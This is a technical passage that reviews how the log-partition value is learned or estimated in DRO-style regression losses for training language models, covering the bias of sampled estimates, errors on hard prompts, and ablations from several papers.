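A share of two thirds happens to give the right log-ratio for the good response, but every share makes the poor response more likely, because its reward is above the starting value. Starting from the correct value of 0.6 fixes the signs of the log-ratios but not their sizes. With an even split, they are +1.5 and −1.5, half of what they should be. A fast value network therefore hurts the policy on isolated prompts, although it helps when many responses or similar prompts constrain the value.

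The split of the residual between policy and value depends on the square of the KL strength $\tau$. If $\eta_\pi g=\eta_V h$, the policy takes half the residual at $\tau=1$ but only 1% at $\tau=0.1$. DRO rescales the policy step by $1/\tau$, which replaces $\tau^2$ with $\tau$ and raises the policy's share at $\tau=0.1$ to 9%. This calculation is consistent with Richemond and colleagues' suggestion that the unscaled loss may be badly conditioned, meaning that it is much more sensitive to one network's weights than to the other's.

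The split also depends on response length. The log-probability of a response is a sum over tokens, so $g$ tends to grow with length, whereas $h$ depends only on the prompt. If the token gradients point in unrelated directions, a response ten times as long has a $g$ ten times as large. If the policy and value would each absorb half of a short response's residual, the policy would absorb 91% of the longer one's. Two responses with equal rewards can therefore get different log-ratios only because their lengths differ.

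Real training departs from this calculation in two ways. First, prompts share weights, so later examples keep moving the value and the policy along the line of exact fits. Second, optimisers such as AdaFactor, which DRO's experiments used, divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels much of the effect of constant factors such as $\tau$ and makes the learning rates matter more. The exact shares will therefore differ from those calculated, but the data still do not determine them.

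A related problem arises when the policy cannot reach its target, for example because it has too little capacity or training allows only small changes. Suppose a response has reward 0.9 and its correct log-ratio is 3, but the policy reaches only 1. With $\tau=0.1$ and $V^*=0.6$, the correct value would leave a residual of 0.2 that kept pushing the log-ratio up. If a value network is trained on the same residual, its estimate instead rises to 0.8, which reduces the residual to zero and removes the push.

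If the network then predicts 0.8 for similar prompts, a response to one of them with reward 0.7 gets a target of −1 when the correct target is +1. The opposite error occurs when most responses in the data are poor and the policy cannot lower their probability far enough, which leaves a negative residual that pulls the value down. In both cases the training loss looks good because the value has adjusted to fit what the policy failed to learn.

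### What DRO's experiments measured

Richemond and colleagues trained two T5 models, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with scored responses. They normalised the rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 over the whole dataset. To evaluate a model, they used another language model, PaLM 2, to judge whether its answers to test prompts were better than a competitor's. DRO with its value network beat the instruction-tuned starting model in 78.9% of comparisons at the smaller size and 81.5% at the larger.

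They also varied the learning rate of the value network in the smaller model. The percentages are wins over the starting model.

| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the value network varies | 76.8% | 78.0% | 78.9% | 79.1% |
| Both networks vary | 73.7% | 78.7% | 78.9% | 78.4% |

A fifty-fold increase in the value network's learning rate raised the win rate by 2.3 points. This suggests that the value network should learn faster than the policy, but the effect is small. The main comparisons had standard deviations of around one point, and the learning-rate sweep has no error estimates, so most of the differences between neighbouring settings could be noise.

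Two features of the set-up may have reduced the effect. The normalised rewards average zero, so a new value network that outputs numbers near zero starts with little shared error. The sweep also used $\tau=1$, where an error of 0.1 changes a response's probability by about 10%. At $\tau=0.1$ the same error changes it by a factor of 2.7, and the $1/\tau$ rescaling, which has no effect at $\tau=1$, would also matter. In a separate test, DRO's win rate fell to 70.5% at $\tau=0.1$. The drop could be due to the larger effects of value errors, or to the policy exploiting mistakes in the rewards when the penalty was weak.

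A second experiment varied the architecture, comparing separate policy and value networks with one shared network, and a single value with multiple values. These runs lasted 10,000 steps instead of 40,000.

| | Single value | Multiple values |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| One shared network | 57.6% | 55.5% |

With separate networks, multiple values scored 4.5 points higher than a single value and won 54.9% of direct comparisons. This is the study's closest measure of the damage from errors that vary by prompt, but the paper describes "single value" in two ways. The main text contrasts one value per batch with one value per token, while an appendix contrasts a value that ignores the prompt with one that depends on it. If the appendix's description is correct, the 4.5 points measure the benefit of prompt-specific values, but if the main text's is correct, they may also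 include a benefit from following the response token by token.

Sharing one network caused a much larger loss: 14.5 points with a single value and 21.1 with multiple values. The shared version took its value from the policy's output scores, so changing the value could directly alter response probabilities. The large loss is therefore better evidence of interference between the two tasks than of inaccurate values.

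Richemond and colleagues also tried the variance loss, which needs no value network. To use only one response per prompt, they computed the variance across a batch of different prompts, which amounts to subtracting one fitted constant from the whole batch. This removes the error common to all prompts but leaves the error that varies between them. The resulting policy could beat the starting model but was weaker than the one trained with a value network. The paper gives no win rate for the variance-loss policy.

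DRO also beat KTO, the other method for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, in 63.4% of direct comparisons with the smaller model and 57.5% with the larger. This result does not isolate the effect of the learned value either, because KTO's loss also has a different shape. In addition, KTO was trained in these runs only on whether each reward was above the batch average, while DRO was trained on the reward itself.

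None of these experiments compared the learned value with an estimate of $V^*$, so the size of the offset error in the trained models is unknown. The evaluation could also have hidden some of the damage, because the researchers saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and reported the one that did best against the starting model. If a run deteriorated late, the reported result would not show it. Some prompts had several responses, which makes the data easier than data with one response per prompt. The study dates from 2024 and covers one dataset and two models that are small by current standards, and the researchers acknowledge that its tasks and scale are limited.

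*Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* compares DRO with its own replacement for the value network. On the same dataset, with T5 models of three sizes, the new method's answers beat DRO's in 83% to 85% of comparisons judged by a Mistral model and 65% to 75% of those judged by a Llama model. The gap is large, but it is hard to attribute to joint training because the replacement sums only the logged responses' terms in the partition function. This puts it far below $V^*$ and pushes the policy to imitate the logged responses.

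### Token-level values in Direct Q-function Optimization

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024) later tested learned values in larger models. Their paper, *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-function Optimization*, extends DRO so that the value network assigns a value to every partial response as well as to the prompt. They sampled 20 answers to each training problem in two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and the harder MATH, with reward 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. On these denser data, plain DRO raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on GSM8K from 39.7% to 60.6%, and the token-level extension reached 63.9%.

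One of their ablations varies $\lambda$, which controls how much the policy relies on the learned values. At $\lambda=1$, the target at each token uses the actual reward and the log-ratios of the remaining tokens, so every partial response gets its own version of the DRO equation. At $\lambda=0.95$, the target relies largely on the value network's predictions for points about 20 tokens ahead. Lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.95 reduced accuracy from 63.9% to 60.2% on GSM8K and from 24.9% to 22.6% on MATH. Errors in the predicted values are a likely reason, since the lower setting puts more of those errors into the policy's targets.

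A second ablation applied importance weights, capped at $e\approx2.72$, to the policy loss, the value loss, both or neither. The figures are accuracies on GSM8K and MATH when the model always picks the most probable next token.

| | Value loss unweighted | Value loss weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Policy loss unweighted | 58.7% / 22.0% | 56.0% / 20.8% |
| Policy loss weighted | 63.5% / 22.3% | 63.9% / 24.9% |

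Weighting the value loss helped when the policy loss was also weighted and hurt when it was not. A possible explanation follows from the free-constant argument. Training the value sets the average residual to zero under the weights used in the value loss. If the policy loss weights the responses differently, the average residual under its weights is generally not zero, and the policy gets an extra push towards or away from the data. The paper does not offer this explanation. Its results have no error estimates, but sampled answers show the same pattern apart from one tie.

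The value network did learn something useful. In one wrong solution, its prediction fell from 0.80 to 0.10 at the step where the reasoning went wrong. During training, its predictions also became more closely correlated with a separate estimate of whether the reasoning so far could still lead to a correct answer. But this correlation reflects how the values are ordered, and a network could order them correctly while predicting values that are too high or too low overall.

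### Learned partition functions in trajectory balance

Work on generative flow networks (GFlowNets) arrived separately at the same loss. GFlowNets are models trained to produce objects with probability proportional to a reward. Their trajectory balance loss includes a learned $\log Z$, which is $V/\tau$ in DRO's notation. These papers often multiply the reward by a factor $\beta$, which corresponds to $1/\tau$.

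*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies this loss to mathematical reasoning. A small, randomly initialised network predicts $\log Z$ from the language model's internal representation of the prompt, and the same squared loss trains it together with the policy. The method divides log-ratios by response length, weights responses by capped importance ratios, and standardises the rewards among the eight responses to each prompt. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way averaged 35.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 32.5% for GRPO. Removing the importance weights cut the average to 26.7%. The paper's ablation section includes no test of the learned $\log Z$.

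*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the partition network's output with random numbers, drawn afresh at each step from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The random version averaged 36.2% across the six benchmarks, slightly above the published 35.6% for the learned version. It did better on three benchmarks and worse on the other three. The paper concludes that the learned term contributes little and attributes this to a mismatch in training time. The policy starts from a capable pretrained model and needs only a few hundred updates, whereas the partition network has to learn from scratch in the same number.

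The details of FlowRL suggest another reason, which is that the network can stay close to the value it first fits. Standardised rewards average zero on every prompt, so the fitted value is also zero on every prompt before the policy moves. On a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, a correct answer has a standardised reward of about 3, so with FlowRL's $\beta=15$ the correct log-partition value is about 45. On a problem that it solves 90% of the time, the correct log-partition value is about 5. Liu, Xu and colleagues chose their random numbers to match the trained network's outputs, so those outputs were mostly between −1.5 and 2.5. The network had stayed close to zero and far from the log-partition value, and a longer run would not necessarily have changed that.

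The result is also weak evidence about fixed datasets. FlowRL samples responses from a recent copy of the policy and applies importance weights, so an error in the value largely cancels from the expected update. Fresh random numbers average out over many steps, but a persistent error on a particular prompt does not. The random numbers' standard deviation of 1 is also small compared with the reward term's 15. The experiment shows that the learned term added nothing measurable in this set-up, but not that large or lasting errors would be harmless. The comparison also reuses the FlowRL figures that Zhu and colleagues had published, instead of running the two versions side by side.

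Liu, Xu and colleagues also blame the partition network for unstable training. In a published FlowRL log, 55 of 421 steps had gradient norms above one million, while the norms for GRPO and their own method never exceeded 6.2. Their method replaces the learned term with an estimate of $V^\pi$, computed by averaging over the responses in each group, and clips large residuals. Without clipping, its gradients were about six times as large on average but still small, so clipping alone does not explain the difference. The evidence against the partition network is indirect, because network outputs between −1.5 and 2.5 could not produce gradients as large as FlowRL's through the residual. Either the outputs sometimes went far outside that range, or something else failed.

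The full method averaged 40.9%, but most of the gain over FlowRL seems to come from the clipping. Without clipping, the average was 37.0%, only 1.4 points above FlowRL and 0.8 above the version with random numbers. FlowRL also failed to converge on two larger models that route each token through only some of their weights, while the new method trained stably on both. But the two methods differ in several ways, so these failures can't be attributed specifically to the learned term either.

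Other researchers had stopped learning $\log Z$ earlier. *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* (2023) warns that a wrong estimate of it can reverse the gradient, which happens whenever the error is larger than the correct residual and has the same sign. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025), which trains language models on responses from older policies, estimates $\log Z$ from several responses to each prompt "instead of training a value network". *$f$-Trajectory Balance* (2026) extends this kind of batch estimate to a wider family of losses.

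## Estimating the value from samples, and what the measurements show

A developer who can score new responses doesn't need a network to predict the log-partition value. The partition function is an average over the reference model's responses, so the developer can sample $K$ responses to a prompt from that model, score them, average $e^{r/\tau}$ and take the logarithm:

$$\hat V(x)=\tau\log\hat Z(x),\qquad \hat Z(x)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{r(x,y_i)/\tau},\qquad y_i\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x).$$

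In Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization (CBPO), Cheng and colleagues estimate the value from samples for every training prompt before the first update, then freeze it. Freezing stops the value from shifting to compensate for what the policy fails to learn, but it also means that an unlucky sample distorts a prompt's targets until training ends.

The method needs a scorer that works on any response, such as a reward model or a program that checks answers. A log of users' thumbs-up marks isn't enough, because no user has rated the new samples. Generating the samples also takes a lot of compute. In CBPO's main runs, the reference model generated 24 of the 40 responses per prompt, although the policy also trained on those 24.

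### Why the estimate is too low on average

The average $\hat Z$ is correct in expectation, but its logarithm is not. If $\hat Z$ is equally likely to be half the true value or one and a half times the true value, its errors cancel, but the errors in $\log\hat Z$ are −0.69 and +0.41, which average to −0.14. This happens because the logarithm is concave, so a shortfall in $\hat Z$ lowers it more than an equal excess raises it. In general, $\mathbb{E}[\log\hat Z]\le\log Z$ by Jensen's inequality. A frozen estimate of $\log Z$ is therefore too low on average, and on a fixed dataset this pushes the policy to imitate the stored responses, whether they are good or bad.

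Cheng and colleagues bound the size of this bias by expanding the logarithm around $Z$:

$$\log\hat Z=\log Z+\frac{\hat Z-Z}{Z}-\frac{(\hat Z-Z)^2}{2\xi^2},$$

where $\xi$ lies somewhere between $Z$ and $\hat Z$. The second term averages to zero. In the third, the average of $(\hat Z-Z)^2$ is $\sigma^2/K$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $e^{r/\tau}$ for a single response, and $\xi$ can't be smaller than $a$, the lowest possible value of $e^{r/\tau}$. This gives

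$$0\le\log Z-\mathbb{E}[\log\hat Z]\le\frac{\sigma^2}{2Ka^2}.$$

The bias shrinks at least in proportion to $1/K$, which sounds reassuring, but on hard prompts the constant in front is enormous.

### A prompt with rare successes

With rewards of 1 and 0, CBPO's $\tau=0.2$, and a problem that the reference model solves 5% of the time, a success contributes $e^5\approx148$ to the average and a failure contributes 1. The true partition function is then 8.37, so $V^*=\tau\log 8.37\approx0.425$. But eight samples contain no success 66% of the time, which makes the estimate of $V^*$ exactly zero. With 24 samples, this still happens 29% of the time.

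The next table gives errors in $\log\hat Z$. Each error equals $\delta/\tau$, so the log-ratio targets are off by the same amount with the opposite sign.

| Samples | Chance of no success | Average error | Root-mean-square error | Bound on the average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | −1.09 | 1.83 | 64.5 |
| 24 | 29% | −0.47 | 1.22 | 21.5 |
| 100 | 0.6% | −0.08 | 0.45 | 5.2 |

The estimate can never fall below zero, so its average error can't exceed 2.12 in size. With 24 samples the bound is ten times that, and it stays above 2.12, adding no information, until $K$ passes about 243. The bound is loose because it uses the curvature of the logarithm at 1, the lowest possible average, which is 70 times the curvature at the true average of 8.37. Using the curvature at 8.37 would give 0.31 for 24 samples, which is closer to the actual 0.47 but still too small because it ignores the case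 where no sample succeeds.

Errors on individual prompts matter more than the average error, because each prompt's estimate stays fixed during training. One success in eight samples gives an estimate of 2.97, which is 0.84 too high. With no successes, the estimate is 2.12 too low. Wrong answers then have a target of 0, so training leaves them at their reference probability when it should divide that probability by 8.4. If a correct answer turns up later, from a demonstration or from the improved policy, its target probability is 148 times the reference probability, when it should be 18 times.

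A smaller $\tau$ increases the error when no sample succeeds. The error is then all of $V^*/\tau$, which for this problem is 2.1 at $\tau=0.2$, 7.0 at $\tau=0.1$ and 97 at $\tau=0.01$. If at least one sample succeeds, the error is roughly the logarithm of the ratio of the observed success rate to the true one, whatever $\tau$ is.

### How the number of samples affected accuracy

Cheng and colleagues varied the number of reference samples used to estimate the frozen value. They kept everything else in training the same, including the stored reference responses, the 16 responses per prompt from the current policy, the timing of updates and the 1,280 optimiser steps. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 16,000 mathematics problems and tested it on four benchmarks, with 32 answers to each of 842 questions. The scores below weight the four benchmarks equally.

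| Reference samples | Average accuracy | Questions solved at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42.36% | 66.52% |
| 16 | 44.15% | 69.09% |
| 24 | 44.56% | 68.72% |
| 32 | 45.27% | 70.15% |

Only the value changed between these runs, so this is nearly a direct test of how much offset errors lower the score. Going from 8 to 24 samples added 2.2 points, nearly as much as the full method's 2.3-point lead over a conventional pipeline of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The experiment can't separate the effect of the downward bias from that of the random errors, since more samples reduce both.

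Each row is a single training run with the same seed. The main results use five seeds and report a standard deviation of about 0.02 points in average accuracy, which seems too small to be the real noise and would make every difference in the table look decisive. On the 30 questions from the AIME 2025 competition, the reported deviation of 0.06 points is about half an answer out of 960, and random sampling of answers alone should make separately trained models differ by more than that. By a rough calculation, this sampling noise is a few tenths of a point on the four-benchmark average, before any noise from training. The gain from 8 to 16 samples is well above that level, but the later gains might not be.

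A second sweep fixed the total at 40 generated responses per prompt, so each extra reference sample meant one fewer response from the current policy.

| Reference samples | Current-policy samples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 37.23% |
| 20 | 20 | 40.65% |
| 24 | 16 | 44.56% |
| 32 | 8 | 42.26% |

In this sweep, 24 samples gave higher accuracy than 32, but the sweep also changed when updates began and how many followed each round of collection, so the result doesn't show that the value was accurate enough at 24. In a separate test with the 24-sample value held fixed, going from 16 to 32 current-policy responses raised accuracy by 1.9 points. Adding that gain to the 42.36% from the first sweep gives an estimate of about 44% for the top row, seven points above the actual result, so something other than the value's accuracy probably caused most of the drop. The bottom row is easier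 to explain, because halving the current-policy responses from 16 to 8 lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in the separate test, which more than cancels the 0.7 points gained from a better value.

### Which prompts have unreliable values

In an appendix, CBPO groups the training prompts by how many of the 24 reference responses were correct and computes a 95% limit on the error in $\log\hat Z$ for each prompt. The table shows the average limit in each group.

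| Correct out of 24 | Share of prompts | Limit with 8 samples | Limit with 24 | Limit with 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 36.7% | 3.91 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| 2–5 | 19.4% | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.09 |
| 6–11 | 5.8% | 1.63 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 12–23 | 19.1% | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 24 | 19.0% | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

These are limits rather than measured errors, and the typical error is probably smaller. But for more than a third of the prompts, the samples can't rule out targets that are wrong by a factor of 18. The reward frequencies in the same appendix imply that about 43% of the prompts in the hardest group, or one in six of all prompts, had no correct reference response. Those prompts have a value close to zero whether the model solves them 5% of the time or never.

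The error limits closely follow prompt difficulty, so similar prompts will tend to have errors of similar size. In the hardest group, many of those errors also have the same sign, because every missed success lowers the estimated value. These errors won't cancel across prompts as independent errors would.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how much the policy improved on its training prompts. Accuracy rose with the number of reference samples in all five groups, but going from 24 to 32 added at most one point in any group, which they judged too little to justify generating a third more samples. The hardest group's gain from that last increase was not unusual. Its error limit also barely changed, so it may need far more than 32 samples.

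### Sampling from the wrong distribution

More samples help only if they come from the reference model itself. Developers often generate text with top-p truncation, which drops the least likely tokens at each step and rescales the rest. The estimate then converges to the partition function of the truncated model, while the regression still uses log-ratios against the original model.

CBPO's appendix separates the two errors. The sampling error shrinks as $K$ grows, but the truncation error does not, and it can have either sign. In the earlier example, if truncation removes some careless mistakes and raises the success rate from 5% to 8%, the estimate converges to 2.55, which is 0.42 too high.

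The appendix also bounds the truncation error by $\log\big(1+(b/a-1)\,d\big)$, where $b$ and $a$ are the highest and lowest values of $e^{r/\tau}$ and $d$ is the total variation distance between the original and truncated models' distributions over whole responses. That distance can be large even if truncation barely changes any single step. If truncation removes 1% of the probability at each of 200 tokens, 87% of the original model's responses would contain at least one removed token. CBPO avoids the problem by sampling the reference responses without truncation.

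### Separate KL strengths for the value and the policy

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same estimate with eight samples per prompt in a method called $A^*$-PO. The method then freezes the values and trains on one fresh response per prompt from the current policy. It uses two KL strengths, $\tau=0.5$ in the estimate and $\tau=0.001$ in the regression.

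The larger strength makes the estimate less sensitive to missed successes. At $\tau=0.5$, a success has only 7.4 times the weight of a failure, and the value for a problem with a 5% success rate is 0.139. A sample without successes misses this whole value, so the error is 0.139 on the reward scale, compared with 0.425 at $\tau=0.2$.

But the regression needs the log-partition value at $\tau=0.001$, which is 0.997 for a success rate of 5% and 0.999 for 50%. The estimates at $\tau=0.5$, even with unlimited samples, are 0.139 and 0.717. The log-ratio targets are too high by these gaps divided by 0.001, or about 858 and 282, which is far more than sampling noise could produce in CBPO.

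The method still works because it trains on fresh responses from the current policy, where an offset drops out of the expected update, and Brantley and colleagues take only about two gradient steps per batch. With $\tau=0.001$, even a log-ratio of 50 changes the residual by 0.05, so the update is nearly REINFORCE with the value as its baseline. If these two settings were used on a fixed dataset, the offset would no longer drop out, and training would make the policy imitate the data.

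In their ablations, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics, using 1 to 32 samples to estimate each value. More samples lowered the regression loss and raised the training reward almost steadily, but test accuracy levelled off at about eight. Since the offset hardly biases these updates, the experiment mostly measures the benefit of a less noisy baseline. It doesn't show that eight samples are enough for stored data, and CBPO's accuracy on a mixed store kept rising beyond eight samples.

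A second ablation varied the KL strength of the estimate from infinity, which gives the mean reward, down to 1/8. Runs with smaller strengths started with a higher regression loss but ended with a lower one, and they reached higher training reward and test accuracy. Using the mean reward gave the worst results. Brantley and colleagues warn that a still smaller strength could give a value estimate too high for the model to reach.

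A lower loss here isn't evidence that the estimate is closer to $V^*$. When the log-ratio term is negligible, the average squared residual on a prompt is $q(1-q)+(q-V)^2$, where $q$ is the current policy's success rate and $V$ is the estimate. An estimate above the reference model's success rate fits badly at first and better as the policy improves, which would produce the observed pattern.

Brantley and colleagues also prove a guarantee whose key step is

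$$|\hat V-V^*|\le\tau\,\min\left\{e^{1/\tau}-1,\ \frac1v\right\}\,|\hat p-p|,$$

where $p$ is the true success rate, $\hat p$ the observed one, and $v$ a lower limit on $p$ across prompts. The form with $1/v$ fails if no sample succeeds. In the example with a 5% success rate and $\tau=0.2$, it allows an error of 0.2, and the actual error is 0.425. The proof bounds the slope of the value by its slope at the true success rate, but the slope is steeper between that rate and zero. At their own $\tau=0.5$ the first form applies in this example and the inequality holds. With a small $\tau$, the guarantee needs enough samples to make a complete miss unlikely.

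Another option is to drop every prompt on which all the reference samples fail. Brantley and colleagues found that this hardly changed accuracy and, with eight samples, cut training time by 28%. It removes the prompts whose estimated value is zero, but it also discards two thirds of the problems with a 5% success rate. The remaining third had at least one success in eight samples, so their estimates are too high, by 0.84 or more at $\tau=0.2$. This may be a good trade-off for on-policy training, but on stored data it would replace underestimates on hard prompts with overestimates.

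### Estimating the value from the training responses themselves

*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) adapts the estimate to systems where the model generating text lags behind the one being trained. Its method, OAPL, treats the lagging generator as the reference model. It generates a group of responses to each prompt, uses them to estimate the value, and then minimizes the same squared loss on them. It periodically copies the trained policy to the generator and discards the stored responses, so that each value is estimated from a single version of the model.

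Using the same responses for both purposes has a useful side effect. With $G$ responses in the group, the target for response $i$ multiplies its probability by

$$e^{(r_i-\hat V)/\tau}=\frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\frac1G\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}\le G.$$

These factors average to exactly one over the group, and none exceeds the group size. If all the responses fail, every target is zero and the group doesn't change the policy. A missed success is therefore a lost chance to learn, whereas in CBPO the same miss can later give a stored demonstration a target that is far too high.

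The cap also limits how much the policy can learn from one group. At $\tau=0.1$, a correct answer to a problem with a 5% success rate should become 20 times as likely. With one success in a group of eight, the target is only a factor of 8, and the policy has to make up the rest after later synchronisations.

Cheng and colleagues analyse this reuse as a source of bias, because a lucky success raises the value and so lowers its own target. Leaving each response out of its own estimate removes this dependence, as they point out, but the value is still underestimated. With one success in eight at $\tau=0.2$, the ordinary target for the success is +2.0, while the correct target is +2.9. If the success is left out, the value is computed from the seven failures alone, which gives a value of zero and a target of +5.

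Ritter and colleagues report that OAPL beat a version of GRPO with importance weights on three mathematics competitions. It also matched DeepCoder, a published coding model, with about a third as many training generations, and training stayed stable when the generator lagged by up to 400 updates. These results show that a sampled value can work on responses from a generator well behind the current policy, at least when the reference model is updated along with the generator. Because they compare whole training methods, they don't measure how much the value estimate contributed.

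### Using the mean reward instead

The simplest substitute for the log-partition value is the average reward of the sampled responses. This avoids errors from the exponential and bias from the logarithm, but it estimates the expected reward rather than $V^*$. On a problem with a 50% success rate and $\tau=0.1$, the mean reward is 0.5 and $V^*$ is 0.931. Every target log-ratio for the prompt is therefore too high by 4.3, which makes the corresponding probability ratio too high by a factor of about 74.

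The gap also depends on the prompt's difficulty. At the same $\tau$, it is 6.5 units for a prompt with a 5% success rate and 0.9 for one with a 90% success rate. Using the mean reward therefore introduces an error that varies between prompts, even with unlimited samples.

The mean can also be noisier than the log-partition estimate at this scale. With eight samples and a 50% success rate, the mean's sampling error is about 0.18 on the reward scale, or 1.8 units of log-ratio. The log-partition estimate is typically off by 0.4 units, except in the 0.4% of cases where all eight samples fail. The choice of estimate matters less on hard prompts, because at a 5% success rate eight samples usually contain no success, and both estimates are then zero.

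### Normalising over the logged responses

A different approach changes the loss or the reward so that nobody has to estimate $V^*$. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* calls its version Reward Partitioning Optimization. It computes the partition function from the logged responses to a prompt, using their reference probabilities and rewards, and needs no new samples. The data must contain several scored responses per prompt. With only one, the target is

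$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac r\tau-\log\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r/\tau}\big)=-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

and the reward cancels. The loss then asks the policy to write the logged response with certainty, however bad it is.

With two or more logged responses, the rewards determine how the responses share the probability, but the targets still assign all of it to them. Suppose two responses each have a reference log-probability of −100, their rewards are 0.9 and 0.3, and $\tau=0.1$. The target log-ratios are about +100 and +94. Their difference of 6 is correct, but both are so large that they push the policy strongly to imitate both responses. This method replaces the sampling error in the value with a systematic underestimate.

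Models much stronger than the small T5 models wrote many of the UltraFeedback responses, so imitation alone could explain much of the method's advantage over DRO. Comparing the method with plain supervised fine-tuning on the same responses, and with a version that uses a frozen estimate of $V^*$, would show how much the partition function adds.

### Turning rewards into ranks

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization, the method of Matrenok and colleagues, uses ranks as rewards. If the original rewards are continuous, the ranks of reference responses spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the partition function is an integral with a known answer:

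$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{q/\tau}\,dq=\tau\,\big(e^{1/\tau}-1\big).$$

At $\tau=0.1$ this gives the threshold of 0.77. The method can train on single responses, but computing the ranks still requires scored reference samples for each prompt.

The sampling error is now in the reward instead of the value. For a response with a true rank of 0.9, the estimated rank has a standard error of 0.11 with eight reference samples and 0.06 with 24. At $\tau=0.1$ these become errors of 1.1 and 0.6 in the log-ratio. They grow in proportion to $1/\tau$ rather than $e^{1/\tau}$, so one rare excellent response can't dominate the calculation. But they differ between responses to the same prompt, so unlike an offset error, they can distort comparisons. Two responses that both beat every reference sample get the same rank of 1, even if one is much better.

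Ties cause a separate problem. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a 5% success rate, correct answers have rank 1 and wrong ones have rank 0.95. At $\tau=0.1$, the log-partition value for these ranks is 0.953, so the formula's 0.770 is too low by 1.8 in log-ratio units. The two log-ratio targets also differ by only 0.5 with ranks, compared with 10 with the original rewards. Rank rewards therefore suit finely graded scores better than pass-or-fail checks on hard problems.

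### Losses in which the value cancels

The variance loss of Richemond and colleagues needs no value if each prompt has at least two responses. Write $s_i=r_i-\tau u_i$ for the reward minus $\tau$ times the log-ratio of response $i$. For a group of $G$ responses, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{2(G-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(s_i-\bar s)^2,$$

where $\bar s$ is the group average. If the responses are independent draws from the data policy, the expected loss is half the variance of $s$ for any group size from two upwards. There is no logarithm of an average, and so no bias of the kind that Jensen's inequality describes. For two responses the loss is $(s_1-s_2)^2/4$, which is the pair regression of Gao and colleagues up to a constant factor.

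Subtracting only the average reward doesn't cancel the value. On the problem with a 5% success rate at $\tau=0.1$, the optimal log-ratios are +3.0 for correct answers and −7.0 for wrong ones, which average −6.5 over reference samples. The group average of $s$ adds 0.65 to the average reward of 0.05 and recovers $V^*=0.70$. Subtracting only the average reward leaves an error of 0.65 in the targets.

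However, the group loss lets the common level of the log-ratios drift on sparse data. Groups in which every response has the same reward also provide no contrast between good and bad answers. When the success rate is 5%, this happens in at least 66% of groups of eight. Rare successes also make a value estimated from samples inaccurate, which gives the regression a wrong target, while in the group loss they leave a gap in the training signal.

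The published comparisons between the two approaches are at most suggestive. Given both correct and wrong demonstrations, offline CBPO averaged 38.3% with the smaller Qwen3 model and 62.7% with the 8-billion-parameter model, while Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs, averaged 37.0% and 61.9%. But CBPO also trained on reference responses, and the two losses have different shapes. In a single run on mixed data, full CBPO scored 44.6% and AGRO, a squared regression with a group baseline, scored 43.2%. A cleaner test would train both losses on identical groups of responses and compare a frozen value with the group average at several success rates.
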